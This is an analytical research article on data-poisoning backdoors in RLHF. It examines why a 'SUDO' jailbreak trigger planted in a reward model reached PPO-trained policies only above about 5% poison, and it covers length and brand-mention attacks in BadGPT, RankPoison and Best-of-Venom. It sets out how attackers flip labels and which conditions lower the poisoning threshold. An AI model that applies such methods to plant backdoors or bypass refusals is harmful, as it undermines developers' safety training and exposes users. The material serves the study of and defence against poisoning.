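# Apparent robustness of PPO-based RLHF to poisoned reward models

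## How does a backdoor in a reward model reach the language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators pick the better of two responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any prompt and response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. They use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and teach them to refuse dangerous requests.

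RLHF depends on comparisons from many people, and a developer can't check every one. That leaves room for data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples. Poisoning can be used to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts but does something the attacker wants when the prompt contains a secret word or phrase, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used "SUDO" as the trigger and compliance with harmful requests as the target behaviour. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to a request and get past the model's refusals.

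In RLHF, the attacker's examples train the reward model, but people use the language model. To affect them, the backdoor must transfer from the reward model to the language model, and whether it does depends on details of the training procedure.

### The stages of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version of the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes it in nearly the same way.

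RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the pretrained model learns to reproduce them.

The developer then collects comparisons by sampling several responses to the same prompt and having an annotator rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators four to nine responses at a time and split each ranking into pairs.

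The developer trains the reward model on these pairs. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, so that it outputs one number instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one that the annotator rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferable to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the loss

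$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes nothing.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, for which the usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model in training goes by the name of the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It gets a prompt and samples a response, known as a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and PPO changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. The objective is

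$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ its parameters, $X$ the prompts used at this stage, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of parting, which keeps the policy from drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

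That price varies enormously between experiments. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001 and suspected that they could do without it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set it at 0.3. Making a response a thousand times as likely as it was at the start costs that response about $6.9\beta$, which is 0.007 points of reward at the lower setting and about two points at the higher. (Reward models don't share a scale, so this is only a rough guide.)

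Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula for the policy that maximises this objective exactly, but PPO only works its way towards it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop: sample a batch from the policy, optimise on that batch for a few passes, sample again. Written for whole responses, the basic estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters is

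$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \hat{A}\big]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the sampled batch, $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\hat{A}$, the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response did than expected. Every term in this average belongs to a response that the policy itself produced. A response that it never samples contributes no term, however high the reward model would have scored it.

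PPO also limits the size of each step. With the setting that did best in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, raising the probability of a sampled action by more than 20% in one round brings no further gain in PPO's objective. For a language model, an action is typically one token (a word or piece of a word).

In commercial use, developers repeat the whole sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers running RLHF in production keep updating the comparisons and the reward model, and Bai and colleagues were already doing so about once a week. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, ran the stages once, on a fixed dataset.

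### How a trigger reverses the ranking

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the attacker is one of the annotators. The attacker writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, puts the trigger at the end, receives two responses from the model and marks the more harmful one as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. They appended the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped their "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Other studies assume a stronger attacker, such as the one in *BadGPT* (2023), who supplies a reward model that already contains a backdoor for other people to train with.

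A reward model can learn a backdoor from a few flipped labels because the prompt is part of its input. All the flipped comparisons contain the trigger and the honest ones don't, so the model can fit both groups by reversing its ranking whenever the trigger is present. Without a trigger, the flipped labels would mostly be outweighed, since they would contradict honest labels on similar prompts and act as noise. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) found that randomly chosen flips with a trigger did more damage than carefully selected flips without one. That result is for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

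The loss function also helps the attacker. Suppose that early in training the reward model ignores the trigger and scores a refusal two points above a harmful response. The loss is about 0.13 on a clean comparison, where the refusal is labeled the winner, and about 2.1 on a poisoned one, where the harmful response is. The slope of the loss has size $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, so the slope is about seven times as large for the poisoned comparison (0.88 against 0.12).

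A backdoor in a reward model is hard to detect because, as *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) points out, it barely affects the model's performance on clean samples. Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward models ranked about 74% of ordinary test pairs correctly at every poisoning rate tested, up to 10% of the comparisons, while the unpoisoned model ranked 73.1% correctly.

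### One poisoned comparison, followed through

For example, a prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's locked house and end with the trigger. The attacker marks a response that explains how as better than one that refuses.

During reward model training, both responses and the label enter the loss, and the score of the explanation rises relative to that of the refusal. PPO reuses at most the prompt. The policy writes a new response to it, and the poisoned reward model scores that response. The attacker wrote the prompt and supplied the label, but can't control or label the new response. If the policy refuses, as a model that has learned to refuse probably will, PPO has no example of the behaviour that would have earned the higher score.

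For the backdoor to transfer, then, four conditions have to hold:

1. On prompts with the trigger, the reward model scores the target behaviour above a safe response.
2. Prompts with the trigger occur during PPO.
3. The policy samples the target behaviour on at least some of those prompts.
4. Enough updates follow for the rewarded rollouts to change what the policy usually does.

The reward model's ranking is the only one of these that the attacker's labels control directly, but a flipped label doesn't always teach what the attacker intends. Sanderson and colleagues show a poisoned comparison about why some people avoid the COVID-19 vaccine. Neither response is dangerous. The honest annotator chose the one that offers a possible reason, so the flipped label rewards the one that declines to speculate, which teaches a reward model little about harmful compliance.

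Whether the trigger appears during PPO depends on where the developer gets the prompts. Rando and Tramèr assume that PPO reuses the prompts from the comparisons. Bai and colleagues did this, but they mixed 137,000 prompts from the dataset with 369,000 written by a language model. If the generated prompts contained no triggers, a trigger in 1% of the dataset's prompts would appear in only about 0.27% of the mixture. Ouyang and colleagues used a separate set of 31,000 prompts for PPO, all from users of OpenAI's API. An annotator who poisoned only the comparisons would have put no triggers into that set.

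PPO may also have few chances to learn the backdoor. The dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned has about 42,500 comparisons, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 212 prompts with the trigger. If PPO samples one response to each prompt, and the policy shows the target behaviour on 1% of triggered prompts (an invented figure), PPO could learn the backdoor from only about two rollouts in the whole run. More than 42,000 others come from prompts without the trigger, where the reward model favours safe responses, and what the policy learns from these can carry over to triggered prompts. When Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor at the SFT stage and then ran PPO with clean data and a clean reward model, the policy almost entirely stopped showing the target behaviour, even when the trigger was present.

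### Why SFT and DPO are more direct

In SFT, the policy learns to imitate the attacker's text directly. The loss on an example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which falls only as the policy makes the response $y$ more likely. An attacker who inserts a prompt with the trigger and a harmful response therefore trains the policy on the behaviour that the backdoor should produce. Sanderson and colleagues altered 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in their SFT data. Before any later training, the policy complied with more than 90% of harmful test requests that carried the trigger.

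DPO is closer to PPO than to SFT in its data, since it uses the same comparisons as a reward model would. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by replacing the reward score in the Bradley-Terry loss with a quantity that comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

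The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. In a poisoned comparison, the prompt contains the trigger and the chosen response is the harmful one, so each such example moves the policy towards the harmful response. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to discover the target behaviour on its own, because the dataset contains examples of it.

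In theory, DPO and PPO optimise the same objective, so with the same poisoned preferences and perfect optimisation they should produce the same policy, including the backdoor. If PPO resists the poison and DPO doesn't, the difference probably comes from how PPO trains the policy in practice. It relies on an imperfect reward model, a particular set of prompts, whatever responses the policy happens to sample, and a finite number of steps.

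### The puzzle

Rando and Tramèr measured how often a reward model scored the safe response higher on test pairs with the trigger added. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model did so 73.3% of the time when trained without poison, but only 42.5% of the time when 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned. That is below the 50% expected by chance but above the 27% or so that a complete reversal would give. Although this small amount of poison damaged the reward model, the policies they trained with PPO showed the backdoor only once about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues got a similar result. When they poisoned 5% of the comparisons and left the SFT data clean, the final policy complied with almost none of the triggered test prompts.

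Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poison. That may be true, but a policy also looks unaffected if any one of the four conditions wasn't met in the experiment. A larger reward model, more triggered prompts, a policy that sometimes complies, or a longer run could each supply the missing condition. An attacker might then succeed with far less poison than the published thresholds.

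## What did the experiment behind the robustness claim find?

The 5% threshold comes from one set of experiments, which Rando and Tramèr presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Whether PPO itself makes the policies resistant depends a good deal on how Rando and Tramèr set up the runs.

### The setup

Rando and Tramèr used LLaMA-2 language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), and the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, an AI company. In the helpful half of the dataset, annotators asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmless half, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the labels record which response was safer. The attack depends on the fact that the same annotator wrote the prompt and judged the responses in each comparison. If one person wrote the prompts and another ranked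 the responses, as Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote, an attacker could still plant the trigger but couldn't choose the label that goes with it.

They poisoned only the harmless half, at rates from 0.5% to 10% of its roughly 42,500 comparisons.

Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned data in all three stages of training. For SFT, they trained the pretrained model on the chosen responses from both halves, including the harmful ones that follow the trigger. The two halves are about equal in size, so the poisoned share of the SFT examples is roughly half the stated rate. They say they left the poison in for simplicity and that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean, but they give no numbers for that case.

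They trained the reward models only on the harmless half, then ran PPO for one epoch (one pass) over the prompts from that half. To save compute, they trained every policy, including the 13B ones, against a 7B reward model. They also added a term to the usual PPO objective to reward the policy for predicting text from a pretraining dataset, so that it keeps its other abilities.

The poisoning rate therefore determines how many harmful examples the policy imitates during SFT, how many flipped labels the reward model is trained on, and how often the trigger occurs during PPO. If a backdoor appears at 5% but not at 4%, any of these could be the reason.

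### The reward models

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out pairs of responses, with and without the trigger. The table gives the models' accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the safe response scores higher.

| Poisoning rate (share of comparisons) | 7B, ordinary pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, ordinary pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
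| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

A poisoning rate of 0.5% lowers accuracy on triggered pairs by about 31 points for both the 7B and 13B models. Rando and Tramèr report an accuracy of 44% at this rate in their introduction, apparently an average over the two sizes. Raising the rate from 0.5% to 1% changes almost nothing for the 7B model. Its accuracy next falls sharply between 3% and 4%, and after 5% it can't fall much further, since a complete reversal would leave it at about 26%.

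The accuracies convert into a rough share of reversed rankings. Let $a$ be the accuracy on ordinary pairs and $t$ the accuracy on triggered pairs. If the trigger reverses a fraction $f$ of the rankings, and does so equally often for right and wrong ones, then

$$t = a(1-f) + (1-a)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{a-t}{2a-1}$$

The 7B reward model's accuracy is 65% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 74% at 3%, 91% at 4% and 95% at 5%. The 13B reward model already reaches 89% at 3%, but no policy was trained against it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, and the margins that Rando and Tramèr plot keep moving in the attacker's favour as the poisoning rate rises.

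Small differences in the table don't mean much. With 2,200 test pairs, chance can move an accuracy by about two points either way, which is probably why the 13B model seems to recover slightly between 3% and 4%. The results in each row also come from only one trained model of each size.

Rando and Tramèr then asked whether an attacker could do better by choosing which comparisons to poison. An "oracle" attacker poisons the comparisons in which a clean reward model sees the largest difference between the safe and the harmful response. A "narrow" attacker poisons only comparisons about one topic, for which they used murder. For 7B reward models, the accuracies on triggered pairs were:

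| Poisoning rate (share of comparisons) | Random choice | Oracle | Narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | not run |

The paper concludes that selecting which examples to poison, rather than picking them at random, makes little difference. That seems right at poisoning rates of 4% and above. It is less clearly right at 3%, where selected examples do nearly as much damage as random ones do at 5%, or at 0.5%, where selected examples do less damage than random ones.

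The narrow attack, which flipped labels only on conversations about murder, reversed the reward model's ranking on most other topics too. Rando and Tramèr used the same test pairs for all their reward models, so the accuracies for the narrow attack cover every kind of harmful request.

The choice of trigger hardly mattered at this stage. All six other strings tested, including a dollar sign, a row of question marks and "BeHarmfulNow", produced similar curves.

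### The policies

To test the policies, Rando and Tramèr drew 224 prompts from the test set, appended the trigger to a copy of each, and had the trained policy respond to both versions. A clean 7B reward model scored the responses, with the trigger removed from the prompt so that only the response could affect the score. If responses to the triggered copies score much lower than responses to the originals, the backdoor has reached the policy.

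Without poisoning, PPO made the responses considerably safer than SFT had, and adding "SUDO" to a prompt had no effect. The backdoor emerged in both the 7B and the 13B policy when 5% of the data was poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. In the samples that Rando and Tramèr print from policies with 1% and 4% poisoning, most responses are short refusals, with or without the trigger. At 5%, most triggered responses comply with the request, although some from the 7B policy wander off topic.

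At 4% poison, the 7B reward model reversed about nine in ten rankings, but the policy trained against it still refused. At 5%, the reward model was only slightly worse, and the policy complied. The number of triggered prompts in PPO also rose only modestly between the two runs, from about 1,700 to about 2,130.

A jump like that might come partly from the experiment's use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose that a policy would open with a refusal 60% of the time and with compliance 40% of the time. Greedy decoding gives a refusal every time, so an evaluator sees no backdoor. A small further shift in the probabilities, past the halfway point, turns every response into compliance. The backdoor could have been growing steadily at 3% and 4% poisoning and have become visible only at 5%. Across 224 prompts, one would expect a policy in that state to comply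 on at least a few, so greedy decoding probably doesn't hide everything. But it hides the probability of the target behaviour, which matters most for judging how far PPO had got towards learning the backdoor.

The scoring also has gaps. Rando and Tramèr report the spread of reward scores, not an attack success rate, so calling an attack "successful" is a judgement about how far the scores moved. And when a reward model is trained only on harmlessness, an answer can score well without being useful. They note that the average reward on prompts without the trigger holds up as poisoning increases, which would help an attacker stay hidden. But at 10% poison, both policies answered several of those prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless enough to score well but which a developer would surely notice.

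In a summary of the paper, Rando and Tramèr write that the 5% threshold does not seem to depend on model size. Their evidence is two policies that differ in size by a factor of less than two, both trained against reward models of the same size. This provides some evidence about the effect of policy size, but none about the effect of reward model size.

### What the poisoned SFT data contributed

Since the policies had seen poisoned examples before PPO, SFT might have contributed to the backdoor at 5%. Rando and Tramèr checked part of this by training 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone, at 5% and 10%. These models did not show the backdoor on unseen prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO makes the backdoor universal, meaning that it works on any harmful request. In their experiments, PPO prevents small amounts of poisoned data from backdooring the policy, but once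 there is enough, it spreads the behaviour more widely than SFT does.

The SFT result is hard to reconcile with Sanderson and colleagues' success in planting a backdoor by SFT alone. The difference may come from the examples. Rando and Tramèr's harmful examples are the responses that annotators rejected, and many of those are only mildly worse than the ones annotators preferred.

Even if SFT alone doesn't plant a working backdoor, it could make the policy slightly more likely to comply after the trigger, which would give PPO some harmful rollouts to reward. A run with clean SFT data would test this, but Rando and Tramèr give no numbers for that version. Sanderson and colleagues' attack failed with clean SFT data, as expected if the poisoned SFT data had helped Rando and Tramèr's attack, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

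### Five variations at 3%

The standard attack failed at a poisoning rate of 3%. Rando and Tramèr used this rate to test what might make it succeed, changing one thing at a time in runs with 7B policies.

The simplest change was to run PPO for two epochs instead of one. The attack then worked with 3% poison, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from 5% poison and a single epoch. Because the longer run included more triggered prompts, they infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. But the two runs also used different reward models, with accuracy on triggered pairs of 38.2% at 3% poison and 28.2% at 5%. The backdoor could just as well have been weaker because the 3% reward model was less affected by the poison. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to run PPO for one and two epochs against the same reward model while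 varying the share of triggered prompts.

In the two-epoch run, a second pass through the same prompts with the same poison lowered the threshold from 5% to 3% or below, so 5% isn't a fixed property of PPO. Rando and Tramèr don't report results for two epochs at 1% or five epochs at 3%.

Restricting the poison to one topic also worked at 3%. The policy complied with most triggered requests related to murder but generalised only a little to other harmful topics. At 3%, the narrow reward model scored the harmful response higher on most triggered pairs, whatever the topic, so it would also have rewarded the policy for complying with requests about theft or drugs. During PPO, however, the trigger appeared only on prompts about murder, and the policy learned the behaviour roughly where it had been trained with the trigger. The reward model is therefore unlikely to have been the only thing limiting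 the backdoor.

The oracle run could have been just as informative. Oracle selection with 3% poison reverses the reward model about as thoroughly as 5% random poison does (29.0% against 28.2%), but the trigger still appears in only 3% of the PPO prompts. If the policy had picked up the backdoor, that would suggest the reward model was the bottleneck; otherwise, the trigger's frequency would be the more likely one. Rando and Tramèr plot a run with oracle poisoning but don't discuss it separately. They describe choosing the most harmful conversations within the murder topic, and they claim success only for the narrow attack.

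They also added the helpful half of the data to both the reward model and PPO. They worried that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering altogether, which would leave the backdoor no behaviour to build on. This made no difference, so a lack of helpfulness data is probably not what stopped the attack at 3%, although the policy could still have been avoiding answers for some other reason.

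Finally, they trained policies at 3% with different triggers and reported the rewards in an appendix figure, without comment. They keep 5% as the general threshold, so presumably none of the other triggers made much difference, but they state this only for the reward models.

### Can tolerance of noisy labels explain the result?

Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to work with many wrong labels. Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that whatever lets it cope with these might also let it cope with poison. Disagreement was common in this dataset, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

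Reward models do tolerate a lot of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which tested reward models on Anthropic's dataset and three others, found that their performance hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. It is easy to see why. Suppose that careful annotators would choose the safe response with probability $q$, and that random errors flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels. The safe response then wins with probability

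$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the safe response wins with probability 0.66, so a reward model that fits the data still ranks it first. But the gap between the scores shrinks from about 2.2 points to about 0.7. The experiments in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* show the same pattern, as the models remain accurate while their confidence drifts towards 50%.

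A backdoor is a different kind of error because the attacker flips every label on prompts with the trigger. For those prompts, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $q'$ is 0.1. The reward model had no noise tolerance with respect to the trigger, so something else must have protected the policies.

The remaining possible explanation is PPO itself. Averaging over many rollouts could cancel out occasional wrong rewards if they were scattered at random, but the poisoned rewards all fall on prompts with the trigger, which the policy can also see. There is also evidence that label errors affect PPO training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes PPO runs without a KL penalty that became more stable when the reward model suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences, though this finding concerns stability and not backdoors.

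Methods that train directly on comparisons seem to tolerate noise even less. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the performance of DPO and SimPO, a related method, dropped rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew. Those flips had no trigger, and the results don't include PPO, so they can't show that PPO is better. They do suggest that some methods of learning from preferences tolerate noise better than others.

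One version of the hypothesis is still possible. Noisy labels shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad responses, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* suggests that Anthropic's labels may be noisier than those of the other datasets. Rando and Tramèr made their poison by flipping these same labels, so the gap on triggered prompts would also be small, but reversed. The policy would then gain little reward by switching from refusal to compliance. If that is what happened, the protection came from the dataset. An attacker who wrote clear-cut prompts and labelled them consistently would avoid this problem, and a developer who paid for better annotation might make the attack easier.

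### The limits that the authors state

Rando and Tramèr are open about how far their setup is from a real RLHF run. Some of their simplifications help the attacker. They assume that nobody checks the labels and that PPO uses the same prompts as the reward model. (Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't expose the attack, because the harmless half consists largely of harmful prompts that honest annotators wrote on purpose.)

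Other simplifications make the attack harder. The responses in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not LLaMA-2. A real annotator would see two responses from the model under attack and could look for prompts on which it sometimes complies. The flipped labels would then reward something the policy already does. In the simulation, the reward model learned to prefer harmful responses that Anthropic's models had written, and a LLaMA-2 policy may rarely have produced anything similar.

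The experiments also did not use online collection, in which annotators keep judging new responses as the policy changes. Online collection could strengthen the attack, because an attacker could reinforce the backdoor in every round, or weaken it, because honest annotators would have more chances to notice odd behaviour and mark it down.

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF brittle and report that their policies sometimes collapsed into very short or endlessly repetitive text. To limit this, they added examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses and tuned settings such as the KL coefficient and the number of training iterations. They argue that the remaining problems don't affect their main contribution, because the policies did raise the reward.

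That defence is reasonable for the attack, because a backdoor that appears in spite of rough training still shows that the attack works. It is less convincing for the claim that PPO resists small amounts of poison, because that claim rests on runs in which the backdoor failed to appear, and poor training could also cause that. PPO did learn to be harmless on ordinary prompts, but these made up at least 95% of the training prompts in every run at or below the threshold, and settings that were good enough for them may not have been good enough for the rest. Rando and Tramèr also don't report repeating runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the threshold would stay between 4% and 5% if the runs were repeated. Other researchers can examine some of the same models, because Rando and Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, the SPY Lab, has released a 7B reward model with 10% poison and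 other models from the paper.

Rando and Tramèr add that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, but the way their dataset was collected makes this doubtful. By Anthropic's account, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of around 4% each. That figure covers all of the data, not just the harmless half, and an annotator who put the same odd word into every prompt for weeks would be taking a risk. Still, one prolific annotator could have come close to the 5% threshold alone, and would have passed the 3% that was enough with a second epoch.

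## Do other attacks on the reward model fade in the same way?

Rando and Tramèr tried to elicit a behaviour that the rest of the model's training suppressed. Other attacks have had easier targets, such as longer answers or mentions of a brand. If PPO itself protects a policy from a poisoned reward model, those attacks should also fade between the reward model and the policy.

Theory doesn't settle whether other attacks fade in the same way. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out how a flipped label shifts the gradient in reward model training. It offers no similar guarantee about the final policy, which may also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

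### Behaviours that the policy already shows

In *BadGPT*, the attack did not fade between the reward model and the policy. The policy is GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward model is DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The policy classifies the sentiment of film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. The attacker wants it to give the wrong answer when the prompt contains the trigger "cf". At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 97.23% of the time in the reward model and 98.37% of the time in the policy. On ordinary prompts, the attacked policy was right 92.64% of the time, compared with 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack.

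This is weak evidence about chat models. The poisoning rate is twice the 5% at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared, although *GREAT* (2025) lists the attack among those that need only 1–5%. The attacker also controls the whole training process and can put the trigger into as many prompts as needed. *BadGPT* doesn't report how many prompts contained the trigger, the length of the PPO run or the weight of the KL penalty.

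More importantly, the target behaviour is a single word that any policy must already use to do the task, since it has to answer "positive" to positive reviews. Even the policy trained without the attack gets about 6% of reviews wrong. PPO would therefore sample plenty of wrong answers on triggered prompts, and it only has to change which prompts get which word.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, used a setup closer to a real chatbot. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on clean instructions, trained a reward model on safety comparisons from a dataset of about 330,000, and ran PPO for one epoch. They tried to make the model give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token.

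RankPoison starts from comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. It keeps those whose two responses a clean reward model scores similarly for safety, then flips the labels on the pairs that differ most in length. In the main experiment, it flipped the labels on 5% of the comparisons and used no trigger.

The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The poison had removed a bias against length without creating a general preference for it. Yet the policy's answers grew from 63 to 86 tokens on average, and 73% of them were longer than the clean policy's answer to the same prompt. Results were similar with LLaMA-13B and with the harmless half of Anthropic's comparisons, the data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, where answers grew by 30%. A 5% poisoning rate on that dataset can therefore still affect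 the policy after PPO, even without poisoned SFT data.

PPO can easily change answer length. Two rollouts almost always differ in length, so every batch contains longer answers to reward, and the policy can lengthen its answers a few tokens at a time.

The attack failed when 1% of the data was poisoned, and Wang and colleagues put the minimum for success at 3%. They interpret this as robustness in RLHF. But poisoning 5% of the data moved the reward model by less than nine points, so poisoning 1% may have hardly moved it. If so, the failure at 1% doesn't show that PPO is robust to a poisoned reward model.

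### A backdoor that did fade

Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor version, triggered by questions that begin with "How". They compared RankPoison with a simpler attack that flips randomly chosen labels among triggered comparisons in which the shorter response had won. Both attacks flipped 5% of all comparisons.

| Attack | Reward model scores longer response higher, with trigger | Policy's average answer, with trigger | Reward model scores longer response higher, no trigger | Policy's average answer, no trigger |
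| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.9% | 65.3 tokens | 43.6% | 62.3 tokens |
| Random flips | 58.6% | 67.1 tokens | 44.0% | 61.3 tokens |
| RankPoison | 64.8% | 80.8 tokens | 44.3% | 71.1 tokens |

Random flips shifted the reward model by 26 points on triggered pairs, but the policy's answers became only 3% longer. RankPoison shifted the reward model only slightly more, by 32 points, but the answers became 24% longer.

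The random attack's outcome resembles Rando and Tramèr's result, with a clear backdoor in the reward model and almost none in the policy. But a shortage of examples can't explain this, since the policy produces longer and shorter answers all the time. The trigger wasn't especially rare either. It must occur in at least the 5% of comparisons that the attackers flipped, and Wang and colleagues put its frequency below 25%. It was also equally common in both attacks.

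The size of the reward, which the table doesn't show, is a likelier reason. RankPoison flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, which may teach the reward model to give more reward for each extra token. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't report the triggered reward gap, but it fits another of their results. They varied the length of reward model training. The model trained for one epoch favoured longer responses most often, but the policy trained against it gave the shortest answers, so a reward model's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to what the policy will learn from it under PPO.

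Surprisingly, RankPoison also lengthened answers to untriggered prompts, by 14% (last column of the table), although the reward model had hardly changed on such prompts. Some of what the policy learned from the backdoor carried over to prompts without the trigger. More PPO training, up to three epochs, also made the RankPoison attack stronger.

### Behaviours that start out rare

Exclamation marks are a harder target than length, because the policy hardly uses them. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour responses with more of them, their frequency in the policy's responses rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. (The 1.70% comes from a policy trained with clean labels, so the rate before PPO may have been different.)

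This attack had no trigger, so PPO could reward exclamation marks on every prompt, which makes up for some of their rarity.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed record of rare behaviours. Its attacks had no trigger and were meant to make a policy mention one of six targets, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in either a positive or a negative light. The 24 attacks covered every combination of target and sentiment on two datasets, the helpful half of Anthropic's comparisons and a set of Reddit questions and answers. The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was the 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5.

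Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy with best-of-N instead of PPO. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from the policy, then trained it to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times. They expect PPO to be vulnerable too, because the reward rose throughout training, but they didn't test it.

They also poisoned the SFT data, as Sanderson and colleagues did in some of their runs. The poison made up 4.6% of the comparisons and 2.3% of the SFT examples in Anthropic's data, and 1% of the comparisons and 5.1% of the SFT examples in the Reddit data. SFT had therefore already trained the policy on the target behaviour when the reward model began to reward it.

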